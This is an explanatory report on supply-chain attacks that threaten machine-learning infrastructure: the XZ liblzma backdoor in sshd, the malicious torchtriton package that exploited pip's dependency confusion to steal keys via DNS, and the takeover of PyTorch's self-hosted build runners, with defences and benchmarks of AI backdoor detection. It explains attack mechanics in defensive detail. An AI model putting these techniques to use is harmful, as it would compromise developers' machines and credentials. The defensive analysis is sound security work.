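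The script went ahead only if it was running as part of a Debian or RPM package build, on Linux with an x86-64 processor (the ordinary Intel and AMD kind) and the usual GNU compiler and linker. It then unpacked the hidden code from the test files and linked it into liblzma. Anyone who compiled the same tarball by hand got a library without the backdoor. Freund suspected that the packaging condition was meant to hinder investigators.

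The target was sshd, the server program that lets people log in remotely over SSH. OpenSSH, the project that writes sshd, does not use the compression library liblzma directly. But Debian, Fedora and some other distributions had modified sshd to notify systemd when it starts, using a library called libsystemd, which loaded liblzma. On those systems, liblzma therefore ended up inside a program that runs as root and accepts connections from strangers. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS did not make this change, so their versions of sshd did not load liblzma.

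The backdoor took control while sshd was starting. The feature that Hans Jansen had contributed lets a library run code while a program is still loading, before the system locks the table that tells the program where to find each function. The backdoor used that moment to replace the function that sshd uses to check RSA keys, a common type of login key. It then checked the certificate from each connecting client for a hidden command, and ran any it found as root before login. Only the holder of one particular private key could send such a command, so other attackers could not have used the backdoor, and scanning servers from outside would probably not have revealed it.

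### How Freund found it

Freund was using Debian unstable, the distribution's development version, when he noticed that SSH logins were taking a lot of processor time. Even a failed login with a nonexistent user name took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He had also seen errors from Valgrind.

Freund recorded what the processor did with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for the point where the two recordings diverged. He traced the delay to liblzma, where the backdoor was searching through sshd's functions. The backdoor had some protection against this kind of investigation. The delay disappeared when he started sshd by hand from a terminal, and the backdoor also appeared to detect some debugging tools. Freund, who described himself as neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer, left much of the code unexplained.

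At first Andres Freund thought somebody had tampered with Debian's package. Once he found the script in XZ's own tarballs, he could not safely report it to XZ, since a maintainer seemed to be involved. On 28 March 2024 he privately told Debian and a mailing list where distributions share security problems. He published his findings the next day, with the injected code that Florian Weimer had extracted and a script by Vegard Nossum for finding vulnerable machines.

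Lins and colleagues count this as a success for open source, because experts from many organisations could examine the same code at once. They think similar attacks are possible on closed software, where outsiders cannot inspect the code. Freund wrote in a follow-up message that he should have said more clearly how many people had helped before publication.

Others put more weight on chance. The Debian developer Otto Kekäläinen writes in his audit, *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* (Optimized by Otto), that everyone was "extremely lucky" that Freund cared about a half-second delay. The podcast Open Source Security (2025), which interviewed Kekäläinen, described the attack as nearly impossible to detect.

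Freund discovered the backdoor by noticing a slow program, not by reading the code, and he could have noticed the same thing in closed software. The public code then let him and others work out the cause quickly. A more careful attacker might have avoided the slowdown.

Still, the backdoor had also caused Valgrind errors, which Red Hat's distributions began seeing on 4 March. Jia Tan published a false explanation and fix on 8 March, then quietly replaced the hidden files the next day, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack*. Anyone who had rejected that explanation might have found the backdoor three weeks earlier. A team can improve its chances of finding a backdoor by installing new releases on a few test machines first, measuring their speed and memory errors, and giving someone time to investigate small, unexplained changes.

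### Which systems it reached

Debian puts new packages into unstable, moves them to testing after some checks, and eventually turns testing into its next stable release. Version 5.6.0 reached unstable on 26 February, two days after publication, and testing on 5 March. Debian went back to older code on 28 March, so users of unstable were exposed for 31 days. Two days later, Debian halted its builds to reinstall the build machines from the stable release, presumably in case the backdoor had affected those machines.

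| System | Distributed 5.6.0 or 5.6.1? | Did its sshd load liblzma? |
|---|---|---|
| Debian unstable | Yes, from 26 February | Yes |
| Debian testing | Yes, from 5 March | Yes |
| Debian stable | No | Yes, but a clean version |
| Fedora Rawhide (development version) and Fedora 40 beta | Yes | Yes |
| Arch, Gentoo and NixOS | Yes | No |

Arch, Gentoo and NixOS were also protected because they do not build Debian or RPM packages, so the script would not have modified their libraries.

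The published lists of affected versions differ slightly. Bonaccorso (2024), in *Debian Security Advisory DSA-5649-1*, listed packages as compromised starting with a test version that Debian received on 1 February. Tukaani's *xz backdoor*, Collin's own statement, lists only the 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 tarballs. The advisory came out on the day of the disclosure, so its wider range was probably a precaution.

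A training cluster would have been exposed only if its machines had x86-64 processors and ran one of the affected test versions of Debian or Fedora, updated during those weeks. They also had to run that distribution's own sshd, started by systemd in the normal way, on a network address the attacker could reach. Few clusters would have met these conditions, because their operators generally prefer stable releases. A container with the altered library but no SSH server would have held the backdoor without giving anyone a way in. An engineer's workstation running a beta version was more likely to be exposed, and an attacker might have used its login keys to get into the cluster.

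The attacker would have had root access to each machine they could reach. On a training machine, they could have read the weights, the data and any stored credentials, changed the code it runs, and installed another backdoor that would remain after liblzma was fixed. Machines in a cluster also tend to accept SSH connections from one another, so a single exposed login server could have given the attacker access to the rest of the cluster.

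Jia Tan's request to Ubuntu came the month before Ubuntu 24.04, a long-term support release that many operators install on servers and keep for years. If Ubuntu had agreed and Freund had ignored the delay, the backdoor could have reached those servers.

### Comparing the tarball with the repository

The backdoored tarball would have passed the usual check, because Debian's tools verify that a maintainer signed the file, and Jia Tan was a maintainer. Hash pinning would not have helped either, since it only ensures that everyone who adopts 5.6.0 gets the same file, and that file contained the backdoor.

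A packager could instead have unpacked the tarball and compared it with the matching version in the repository. One Debian developer wrote on the Debian mailing list (2024) that they usually did this and had assumed other packagers had tools for it. The developer thought an automatic check might have kept the backdoor out of Debian.

However, such a check also finds many harmless differences. XZ's tarball includes a large set of generated configuration files, and some projects add manuals or leave out test data. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, says that a proposal to require identical contents in NixOS would be impractical for this reason. Packagers soon stop reading the extra files when every release has dozens of them.

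A narrower comparison would have exposed the altered script. The script was a copy of a file that the GNU project publishes for anyone to use, with lines added and the serial number changed from 3 to 30. A tool could set aside every file that matches a published original or that the tool can regenerate, and show a person only the remaining files, which in XZ's case would have included the script.

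Building from the repository instead of the tarball avoids the problem. It would have kept the backdoor out of both releases, because the test files do nothing without the script, which never entered the repository.

But Jia Tan could also write to the repository. In the Debian mailing list's *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), Vincent Bernat argued that if Debian had built from Git, Jia Tan would have put the script there. Another participant replied that more developers build and test from the repository, so somebody might have noticed it. An LWN reader, mdeslaur (2024), doubted this in *A backdoor in xz* and pointed out that the script was easy to spot because the tarball didn't match the repository.

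Jia Tan also sabotaged code in the public repository, which supports those who doubt that building from Git would have stopped the attack. On 28 February a subtle typo entered a small test program that XZ's build uses to check whether the machine supports Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program restrict its own access. The typo made the test always fail, so XZ never used the protection. The record lists Collin as the committer, and he may have missed the error. Apparently nobody else noticed it before Freund's report. However, a scrambled script that runs code from test files would have been much harder to pass off as a mistake, and each change in a repository has an author, a date and a stated reason that others can question. Building from Git would probably have made the attack harder and riskier without ruling it out.

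Building from the repository instead of the release tarball is also a bigger change than it sounds. Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages on which popular internet-facing servers depend. Only ten used the archive generated automatically from the repository, and for nine the researchers could not establish where the code came from. NixOS could not build XZ from its repository at the stage where XZ was needed, because that build requires Autoconf, which itself depends on XZ. It used the tarball to avoid this circular dependency.

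Arch switched its source for XZ to the Git repository on 28 March 2024, and the operating system Haiku moved to GitHub's automatic archives two days later. Debian has changed more slowly. According to Optimized by Otto, by October 2025 Debian's developers tracked 93% of its source packages in Git on the project's own server, but not important ones such as Bash. Debian also still had no system then to ensure that what it distributes matches what is in Git. A newer service, tag2upload, lets developers publish packages directly from Git, and its use is growing.

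### Rebuilding the package

A build is reproducible if two people who compile the same source under the same conditions get identical files. This lets outsiders check a distribution's work, because a compromised build machine will produce different files from an uncompromised one. Reproducibility alone would not have exposed the XZ backdoor because, as Lins and colleagues explain, everyone would have started from the same tarball and reproduced the same backdoor.

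Malka, a NixOS developer, devised a check that builds XZ once from the tarball and once from GitHub's automatic archive, then compares the two copies of liblzma. If the extra files in the tarball are harmless, the copies should be identical, so nobody has to read the differences between the sources.

The first trial on the backdoored version 5.6.1 found no difference because the script does nothing unless it is running in a Debian or RPM package build. When Malka changed one setting to imitate an RPM build, the two libraries differed. The one built from the tarball was 258 KB, the clean one was 210 KB, and the larger one contained functions that the other did not. The comparison therefore has to take place in the same environment that a distribution uses to build its real packages. Debian or Fedora could have done that, but NixOS would have found no difference when testing its own packages.

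The method also needs packages that build reproducibly. XZ did so in all 17 versions of the NixOS package collection that Malka sampled from 2017 to 2023. In 12 of those versions, one or two of the other basic packages failed to, but they were consistently the same ones, so a distribution could exclude them and still check the rest.

Projects can make the tarball itself reproducible, as the database project PostgreSQL has done, so that anyone can generate it from the repository and check whether it matches the published one. Lins and colleagues also propose a public log that links each published file to the exact source version it came from. In May 2026 Debian began to keep out of testing any new package it cannot reproduce and any existing package that stops being reproducible (Debian, *bits from the release team*, 2026). This rule makes a hijacked build machine much easier to detect, but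 it would not have stopped XZ 5.6.0, because Debian would have rebuilt the packages from the backdoored tarball it had accepted.

### Opaque files and needless dependencies

The test files were the part of the backdoor that anyone could see. No test used the two files in 5.6.0, and a reviewer might have caught the backdoor by checking for this. Jia Tan replaced the files in March, claiming that the originals had come from random data on a local machine and that the new ones used a fixed seed so that people could recreate them. A reviewer could have tested this claim by asking for the program and the seed and trying to recreate the files.

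Lins and colleagues recommend that projects store the commands that generate test files instead of the files themselves, and run those commands when testing begins. Some files would be hard to generate this way, such as a damaged archive from a user's bug report. For those, the build system can compile the library in a sandbox that has no access to the tests, since compiling does not require test data. Unlike a review, this works even if nobody suspects anything. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) shows that isolating the build phases in this way would have kept the backdoor out of liblzma.

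Removing the unnecessary dependency would have been better still. Developers mentioned reducing libsystemd's dependencies in late January 2024, and on 29 February one of them proposed that it stop linking to liblzma. The project merged the change on 5 March, the day the backdoor reached Debian testing. The change appears to have been routine cleanup. It would have defeated this attack on every distribution that adopted it, but machines with the older libsystemd remained exposed.

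This check takes the least effort, because it doesn't require judging whether Jia Tan is honest. A defender of a training stack can start with programs that run as root or accept network connections, list the libraries each one loads, including transitive dependencies, and ask why the program needs them. On Debian, for example, sshd loaded a compression library to send systemd a notification.

Removing a dependency protects only the program that drops it. Package installers and the Linux kernel also use XZ's code, so Jia Tan would have had other targets. The sabotage of Landlock affected the xz command and not the library, which suggests that at least one other plan was under way. When a program needs a risky library, Lins and colleagues suggest running it in a separate process with few permissions, as web browsers and Android do for code that handles untrusted files. Their main reservation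 is the work involved, since each program needs its own design.

### Automated and AI-assisted detection

None of these checks involves reading the code for malice, and few teams have people who could do that for thousands of packages. Several groups have measured how well software can do it.

Fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs, is already a common way to find crashes. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) adapts it to find backdoors. The paper's tool, Lily, records which types of request a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm if an input produces a combination of request types that is unusual for the new version and that the old version does not produce for the same input.

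The test of Lily used 13 programs planted with known backdoors and gave each run ten minutes. Lily caught the backdoor in 90% of runs on single commits and 83% of runs on whole releases. It raised false alarms in 0.2% of runs on clean commits and 4.3% on clean releases. It also reduced how much reviewers had to read, from 1,407 changed lines to seven for a backdoored release of the file server vsFTPd.

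XZ was not among the programs tested, and its backdoor would have been hard for Lily to detect. Lily has to generate by chance the input that triggers a backdoor, and varying the input will not produce a command that requires the attacker's private key. Kokkonis and colleagues acknowledge that cryptographic checks like this can defeat Lily. They add that code that fuzzing never reaches shows up in coverage reports and may attract attention, which could be why Jia Tan disabled part of XZ's testing in 2023.

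Language models can examine code without running it. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (Udeshi, Putrevu et al., 2025) tested models that compare a program's compiled code before and after an update. The model summarises each changed function, scores how sensitive the function's behaviour is, and uses the highest-scoring functions to decide whether the update is malicious. The test set had 392 updates of six open-source programs. GPT-5 mini, the best model in the full test, caught 64% of the malicious updates, and 98% of the updates it flagged were malicious.

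That second figure is higher than it would be in normal use, because three-quarters of the updates in the test were malicious. The overall results imply that the model flagged about four of the 98 clean ones. At the same rate, a team that received 1,000 updates a month, nearly all of them clean, would get around 40 false alarms a month.

Udeshi and colleagues also tried the method on liblzma, comparing version 5.4.7 with 5.6.0. GPT-5 marked the update as malicious and described the injected functions as atypical for the library. GPT-5 mini classified the update as harmless when given its own summaries, but as malicious when given GPT-5's. The result is encouraging, but the attack had been widely known for more than a year, so the models may have learned about it in training.

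Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues gave AI agents a harder task in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (2026). The agents had no earlier version to compare against and usually had to identify the exact function that contained the backdoor. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 49% of the tasks, although the backdoors were fairly obvious. In one program it found the function that ran an outsider's commands, but assumed it was a normal feature and moved on. Across all the models, 28% of the tests on clean programs ended in a false alarm.

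Results vary widely by model and are improving. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the ranking for the same benchmark, lists scores of 21% for a model from March 2025 and 49% for the best model from February 2026. One version of GPT-5.2 found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms. Stronger models have come out since, so a team should test current ones before relying on these figures. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (August 2026) found that agents with strong skills on source code still struggled with compiled code.

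Language models are good at detecting packages that are entirely malicious. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) compared tools that screen packages on npm. The best combination of two tools, one of which used a language model, scored 97.02% on F1, a measure that combines the share of malicious packages caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A pair without a language model scored 95.15%. To limit the cost, the study suggests running a fast scanner on every package, which takes under three seconds each, and using a model to examine only the packages it flags. Such tools are a sensible filter for newly published packages, but a high score on npm is little evidence that they would catch a backdoor that a trusted maintainer has spread across a build script and two test files.

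With XZ, the tarball was the most promising place to use a model, because the altered build script was obscure but still readable text and the model would not have had to interpret machine code. Optimized by Otto suggests using the comparison tool diffoscope to report all differences between two releases, then asking a model to list any that might introduce a backdoor. A team could do the same with the differences between a tarball and its repository, which people tend to skip because there are so many. Reviewers should use the model's answer to decide what to read first, but it should not be the only approval a release needs, since Opus 4.6 gave an innocent explanation for the backdoor when the code was in its input.

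## Controlling where packages come from and who can build them: two weaknesses in PyTorch's releases

Checking a release against its source helps only if the installer fetches that release and the project controls the machines that build it. PyTorch has had trouble with both. In December 2022, pip installed a stranger's torchtriton package for users of PyTorch's nightly builds instead of PyTorch's own package of the same name. In the summer of 2023, two security researchers gained enough control over PyTorch's build pipeline to publish releases in its name, and reported the weakness without harming anyone.

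### One name on two indexes

Companies often keep internal code on a private package index and fetch everything else from a public one, such as PyPI. Suppose a company has an internal package called acme-billing, and nobody has registered that name on PyPI. An outsider can upload a different acme-billing there, and an installer that checks both indexes may choose the outsider's.

The security researcher Alex Birsan described this method, dependency confusion, in February 2021, after using it to get into 35 companies, including Apple, Microsoft, Netflix and Tesla. According to Malwarebytes' *Researcher's audacious hack demonstrates new type of supply-chain attack* (2021), Birsan earned $130,000 in bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of security flaws. The method worked with the standard installers for Python, JavaScript and Ruby. Willison (2021), in *10th February 2021*, warned Python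 users about pip's `--extra-index-url` option, which makes pip search another index as well as PyPI and install the highest version it finds in either.

Birsan exploited a weakness in how the companies had configured their installers, so each had to correct its own settings, according to CNCF's *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise*, an entry in a catalogue of supply chain attacks. He did not need to steal a password or change an existing package. Users and maintainers had been arguing publicly about pip's behaviour since February 2018, as adamcysec recounts in *PyTorch Dependency Confusion Attack*.

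Machine-learning software is especially exposed to dependency confusion because projects put builds for different hardware on separate indexes and asked users to add the right one. They did this because the labels on a Python wheel could not adequately describe which GPU it was for. Stufft (2023) explains this in *PEP 708*, a proposal for preventing the problem.

### The false torchtriton package

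In late 2022, PyTorch's nightly builds used a special version of the GPU compiler Triton, called torchtriton, which PyTorch published only on its nightly index. The file was too large for PyPI, according to adamcysec, and PyTorch had not registered the name on PyPI. Someone else registered it and uploaded a copy of the package with an extra program inside.

PyTorch found out at about 4:40 pm GMT on Friday 30 December and published a notice the next day warning everyone who had installed a nightly build on Linux with pip since 25 December. Users of the stable releases were not affected, because those releases did not depend on torchtriton.

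The extra program collected the machine's name, the username, the current folder, the addresses of the DNS servers, and the environment variables, settings that often include access tokens for cloud services. It also read the machine's lists of users and known hosts, the user's Git settings, everything in the folder for SSH login keys, and the first 1,000 files in the home folder. It could send only files smaller than 99,999 bytes, which ruled out most datasets and model weights but not login keys.

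The program sent the data out disguised as DNS queries, the requests computers send to look up internet addresses. In *PyTorch*, an analysis of the program, Ducklin points out that some networks filter other outgoing traffic strictly but let these queries through. Each query holds very little, which may be why the program limited how many files it took. The program encrypted the data with a key stored in its own code, so anyone with a copy of the program and a record of the queries could read them. The keys it stole may therefore have reached people other than the uploader.

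The program ran only when something imported triton, not when the package was installed. PyTorch did not import triton by default, which must have spared some users. However, a member of PyTorch's forum noted that many people were trying the nightly builds for TorchDynamo, part of a new system for speeding up models, and those people were probably more likely than others to import triton. Nightly users were also unusually good targets because, as Ducklin observes, many of them develop PyTorch or software that uses it, and may hold keys to their employers' build and production servers.

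Estimates of the number of downloads vary. SC Media's *Popular machine learning framework PyTorch compromised with malicious dependency* gives more than 2,300, a figure from the news site BleepingComputer. Wiz's *Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI* gives more than 3,000, compared with about 1.5 million downloads of torch in the same period. Neither figure measures the number of victims, because an automated system may download a package many times and never import it.

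### The uploader's explanation

The domain that received the data displayed a notice describing the package as research. According to the notice, the package sent only "metadata", such as the machine's name, so that the researcher could warn affected companies and then delete the data. On 1 January somebody claiming to be the uploader apologised in a statement to BleepingComputer, reproduced by SC Media. The person said they had collected more data this time because names had often not been enough to identify victims in earlier tests, and that they regretted doing so. They also claimed to have reported the problem to Facebook on 29 December, offered to hand over the package and deleted all the data.

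Some evidence supports this account. Safety's *Torchtriton*, a record of the package's history on PyPI, lists a version 3.0.0 from 30 December, described as a test for dependency confusion. Ducklin says the package was replaced with an empty one at 08:38 UTC that day and credits PyTorch with the change. But PyTorch learned of the package only eight hours later, and was still asking PyPI for control of the name when it published its notice. So it was probably the uploader who made the change, before any public warning.

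Other evidence is harder to reconcile with the claim that this was research. TechRadar's *PyTorch hit by severe security compromise* reports that the program took private keys, hid its code and used known techniques to avoid analysis in virtual machines. In a blog post quoted by SC Media, Tzachi Zornstain of the security company Checkmarx called taking such keys unacceptable for a security researcher. Yotam Perkal of Rezilion, another security company, accepted that the uploader meant no harm but thought the test had crossed ethical limits. Wiz noted that nobody had verified the claim and advised affected users to replace their keys. That was sensible, since users could not confirm that the uploader had deleted the keys or that nobody else had copied them in transit.

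### How pip chooses between two copies

In its notice, PyTorch blamed pip's preference for PyPI, which it said "takes precedence" over other indexes. Several news reports repeated this. Pip's documentation, PyPA's *pip install*, describes a different rule. Pip checks every configured index, gives none of them priority, and installs the latest version that meets the requirements. If two indexes offer that version, pip treats either copy as acceptable.

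Suppose PyTorch's index has version 2.0.0 of a package, and a user adds that index alongside PyPI. The table shows which copy the user gets, depending on what a stranger has uploaded to PyPI. The last column is for uv, a newer installer with a different rule.

| Stranger's version on PyPI | pip, any version allowed | pip, exactly 2.0.0 required | uv, any version allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | PyTorch's 2.0.0 | PyTorch's 2.0.0 | PyTorch's 2.0.0 |
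| 0.0.1 | PyTorch's 2.0.0 | PyTorch's 2.0.0 | PyTorch's 2.0.0 |
| 2.0.0 | Either copy | Either copy | PyTorch's 2.0.0 |
| 3.0.0 | The stranger's 3.0.0 | PyTorch's 2.0.0 | PyTorch's 2.0.0 |

If pip may install any version of a package, an attacker can get it to choose a fake copy by giving that copy a higher version number than the real one. Requiring an exact version prevents this, but an attacker can still upload a fake with the same version number, so that both packages meet the requirement.

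It is unclear which of these happened with torchtriton. Adamcysec writes that the uploader chose a higher version number than PyTorch's. But in the Hacker News discussion *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th* (ivan_z2000, 2023), a commenter who inspected the packages found that a nightly build of torch required exactly version 2.0.0+0d7e753227, and that PyPI had a torchtriton with the same number. If so, pip would not have installed a higher version, and must have resolved a tie in PyPI's favour. PyTorch's phrase would then describe what happened, though pip's documentation does not guarantee such a preference. Safety lists the malicious version only as 2.0.0, which does not settle the question.

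The difference matters because PyTorch's repair depends on pip choosing the highest version number. PyTorch renamed its package to pytorch-triton and registered version 0.0.1 of a harmless placeholder under that name on PyPI. If PyPI always took precedence, pip would have given every nightly user the placeholder. Instead, pip installs PyTorch's own versions because their numbers are higher.

PyTorch also withdrew the nightly builds that depended on torchtriton, but missed some. After someone writing for the project announced that they were all gone, a commenter in the Hacker News discussion could still download one dated 30 December. That build was for machines without a GPU and needed torchtriton only if the user asked for an optional feature, so the risk was small. But it required the exact malicious version of torchtriton, so the newer, empty package on PyPI would not have protected users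 who asked for that feature.

### Remedies and their costs

A project can register its package names on PyPI before anyone else does. This takes minutes and protects every user, including those who have never heard of dependency confusion. PyTorch's forum describes it as the common approach, which NVIDIA also uses. But the project has to remember to do this for every new package, and an index may refuse to reserve a name, or someone else may already have it. A company's placeholder package also reveals the name of an internal package. Whoever controls the placeholder can attack users by uploading a higher version, so the account that owns it needs the same protection as the real package's account.

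**Using a single index.** Pip's `--index-url` option replaces PyPI instead of adding to it, so a stranger's upload to PyPI has no effect. The replacement index has to supply every dependency. PyTorch's nightly index already holds many of them, which makes this practical for a basic installation. A company with more varied needs can run an internal mirror. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs recommended this to SC Media, but conceded that it takes a lot of effort and works only if every developer's installer has the right settings. The mirror also has to distinguish private packages from public ones with the same name. Otherwise, as Stufft points out, the same confusion occurs in the mirror instead of the installer.

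In **hash pinning**, a team lists the hashes, or fingerprints, of the files it has accepted. With the `--require-hashes` option, pip refuses any file whose hash is not on the list, whatever its name, version or index. There is no practical way to construct a different file with the same hash as an accepted one.

Hash pinning would have blocked the malicious torchtriton package on any machine whose list of hashes was made before 25 December, because pip would have rejected the file even if its version number matched. But pinning doesn't check whether the recorded file is safe, so a team that made its list on 27 December could have recorded the malicious file as the correct one and then installed it on every machine.

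The list also has to cover transitive dependencies. For the current version of torch, that means at least 27 packages, some with a different file for each kind of machine. Tools can produce the list automatically, although Stufft objects that this leaves the tool to decide which index to trust. Nightly builds are the worst case because a team that follows them needs new hashes every day. Such a team would have had little protection during the five days of the attack. Most training runs do not need daily updates and can keep one list for weeks.

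**Giving indexes an order.** According to uv's *PIP COMPATIBILITY*, uv searches indexes in order, starting with any that the user has added, and stops at the first one that has the package. It would have found torchtriton on PyTorch's index and never looked at PyPI's copy. *PEP 766*, a Python Enhancement Proposal, calls this index priority and calls pip's rule version priority. uv calls pip's rule "unsafe-best-match", but according to the proposal, the danger comes from adding an index that may contain malicious packages, not from the rule itself. That is true, but PyPI accepts uploads from almost anyone, so nearly every pip user relies on such an index.

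Index priority has drawbacks too. If PyTorch's index has an old copy of numpy, uv will not install a newer one from PyPI, even if the newer one fixes a security flaw. Stufft's main objection is that a wrong order fails silently. If an index near the top of the list starts to offer a package that users have been getting from elsewhere, their installers will switch to its version without warning.

Users can avoid this by assigning each package to an index. Pipenv, another Python tool, has dropped support for unrestricted extra indexes in favour of this method. But users have to know which packages to assign, and many who asked for torch would not have known that torchtriton came with it. Stufft gives an example of a rule that sends every package whose name begins with "torch" to PyTorch's index and everything else to PyPI. That rule would have covered torchtriton but not its replacement, pytorch-triton.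 The installer would have looked for pytorch-triton on PyPI and found the placeholder.

Stufft's own proposal, PEP 708, would have made the installer stop with an error if it found the same name on two indexes. It would continue only if the user had chosen an index for the package, or if the indexes published data showing that both copies belonged to the same project. Under this rule, nobody would have received the false torchtriton by default in December 2022. Nightly installations would have failed until PyTorch or its users resolved the clash. A stranger could still have disrupted installations by registering a name, but could not have run any code.

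The proposal never came into general use. It needed support from pip, PyPI and at least one other index, and only PyPI added it. Installer developers had little reason to add support while hardly any index published the data, and without that support index operators had little reason to publish it. By 2026 projects had made 880 entries in the new field on PyPI. Only 13 pointed to another index, seven of them from a single user, and most of the rest linked to source code. In *Proposal: Withdraw/reject PEP 708*, Moore (2026), who had the final decision, gave this lack of adoption as the reason for rejecting the proposal. Moore also thought it had discouraged work on simpler solutions.

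Pip still follows the version rule. Brabban tested it with harmless packages in *How to get pwned with --extra-index-url*, confirmed that the attack works, and reported that pip's maintainers had refused to change the rule. One reason is that some users rely on combining indexes, for example to get builds for unusual hardware. Another is that volunteers do most of the work on pip, as adamcysec notes. According to Moore, the maintainers now plan to add index priority. PyTorch relies on its placeholder, and its stable release now gets Triton from PyPI under the name triton. In April 2026 PyTorch's own index still did not publish upload times, which pip needs to enforce a release delay.

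Until pip changes, a team that trains models can combine two of these remedies. It can create its list of hashes on one carefully configured machine, with a single index or an explicit index for every package, and make all other machines install only packages that match the list. The team then decides where packages come from only once, in a place where somebody can check the decision. If a laptop or training server had a wrong setting, the installation would usually fail instead of letting in a malicious package that could steal keys.

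### Control of PyTorch's build machines

None of these remedies would have stopped a malicious new release from PyTorch itself. John Stawinski and Adnan Khan showed in 2023 that an outsider could have produced one, and Stawinski published the details in January 2024.

PyTorch keeps its code on GitHub, whose build service can test each pull request automatically, which means running code that a stranger may have written. The job can run on a machine that GitHub provides or on a self-hosted runner, a machine that belongs to the project. GitHub advises against self-hosted runners for public projects, but PyTorch had several. Judging by their names, some were used for testing on AMD's GPUs. Machine-learning projects have more reason than most to run their own machines, since they need to test on hardware that a general build service may not offer.

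By default, GitHub required a maintainer's approval for these tests only when the person submitting the code had never contributed to the project. Stawinski and Khan found a spelling mistake in PyTorch's documentation and submitted a correction. Once PyTorch accepted it, their pull requests could start jobs without approval, as Willison (2024) describes in *14th January 2024*. The correction was genuine and a maintainer had no reason to refuse it, but it was a mistake to treat it as evidence that Stawinski and Khan could safely run code on PyTorch's machines.

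PyTorch also reused its runners from one job to the next, so code from the researchers' job could keep running after the job ended, while PyTorch's own jobs ran on the same machine with temporary credentials. The researchers copied one of these and used it to obtain longer-lasting credentials from other parts of the pipeline.

According to SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain Compromise*, those credentials gave access to more than 93 of the PyTorch organisation's repositories, some of them private, and administrative control over several. The researchers could have replaced files on PyTorch's GitHub release pages or uploaded releases to its Amazon storage. They demonstrated this by changing the title of one release and confirming they could write to the storage. They did not establish which users downloaded from that storage, so it is unknown how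 far a false release there would have spread.

The researchers could probably also have altered PyTorch's main code. PyTorch required a second account to approve changes to it, but they had credentials for two of the project's automated accounts, so they could have proposed a change with one and approved it with the other. They did not try this, although earlier changes in the project suggested that it would work. A rule requiring independent review would have hindered Jia Tan in the XZ case, but an intruder who controls both accounts can get around it. To prevent this, the approval has to come from a person, through an account that the build pipeline cannot use.

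The researchers also used a credential they had taken to delete the logs of their own jobs. A project that wants to be able to investigate an intrusion should therefore send copies of its build logs to a system where the pipeline can add entries but not change or delete them.

### Disclosure and repair

Stawinski and Khan reported the problem on 9 August 2023 to Meta, which created PyTorch and handled the report through its bug bounty programme. The next day, Meta passed the report on. On 16 October, Meta told Stawinski and Khan it considered the problem mitigated, and they replied that they disagreed. On 15 December, it awarded them $5,000, plus 10% because the payment was late.

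PyTorch had been warned earlier in 2023, when another researcher, Marcus Young, ran code on one of its self-hosted runners and received $10,000. The danger may have looked smaller then because Young did not go on to collect release credentials, but it came from the same kind of machine.

Khan had also found a similar weakness at GitHub itself. *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* (Khan, 2023) describes access that would very probably have let an attacker put malicious code into the standard images for GitHub's own build machines, which many other projects use. GitHub paid $20,000 for the report. The two researchers then identified thousands of other exposed repositories, according to SecurityWeek. Anyone can see which projects use self-hosted runners from public configuration files and job logs. A scanning tool can collect this information automatically, and maintainers can run the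 same scan on their own projects.

The researchers recommended requiring approval for jobs from all outside contributors. This takes one change in a project's settings, but PyTorch chose to add several other controls instead. With thousands of contributors, approving every job would have been a considerable burden, and it would have protected PyTorch only as long as the maintainers read each change before approving it. Stawinski remained doubtful about PyTorch's solution but had not examined it closely enough to judge it.

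Isolating the build machines depends less on human attention. A project can test outside code on a temporary machine that holds no valuable credentials and cannot reach the rest of the network. The code may still misbehave during its test, but the machine is deleted afterwards, along with anything the code left behind. The project builds releases on separate machines that run only accepted code, and only the final publishing step receives the upload credential.

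Giving each test a clean machine is easy with ordinary rented machines and harder with GPUs. GPU servers are expensive, so projects want to keep them busy, and restoring a physical server to a clean state after every test takes time. A project can instead give each job a fresh virtual machine on the same server, which costs less but relies on the software that separates the virtual machines. Keeping release credentials away from any machine that tests outside code is the most important step, and costs less than either approach.

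AI companies face the same problem in their private pipelines, even if no outsider can submit a pull request, because their build jobs install and run outside packages. If one of those jobs had imported the fake torchtriton, the package would have sent its uploader the job's environment variables, where pipelines often keep credentials. The uploader would then have had much of what Stawinski and Khan obtained by submitting a spelling correction.

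Criminals have since used a build pipeline to reach users of another AI library. On 4 December 2024, a malicious version of Ultralytics, a library with almost 60 million downloads, appeared on PyPI and installed software that mines cryptocurrency. *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (Schneier, 2024) quotes a summary that traces the attack to a flaw in the project's use of GitHub's build service, of a kind already known and previously reported. The attackers could have used the same access to collect login keys instead of installing a payload that was conspicuous and not very profitable.

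Hash pinning gives partial protection against this kind of attack. If an intruder replaces the file for an existing version, the new file's hash won't match the pinned one and pip won't install it. If the intruder publishes a new version, as happened with Ultralytics, a team with pinned hashes is safe until it updates. The team then has to decide whether to trust the new file without help from the hash.

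### The effort an attacker needs

The person behind torchtriton did not need anyone at PyTorch to trust them. PyPI let them register the name, and users' installers then downloaded the malicious package from there. Ducklin found that the domain used to receive the stolen data was registered on 21 December, four days before the first affected installations. Stawinski and Khan needed very little trust, which they earned by correcting one spelling mistake. An attack on a widely used project can therefore take far less preparation than the 29 months Jia Tan spent working on XZ.

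Almost any programmer could have prepared the false package after reading about Birsan's work, but getting from a PyTorch test machine to the project's release credentials took specialised knowledge, which Khan and Stawinski had built up over a summer of research. They could reuse that knowledge on thousands of other projects, so each further target would have taken them much less work.

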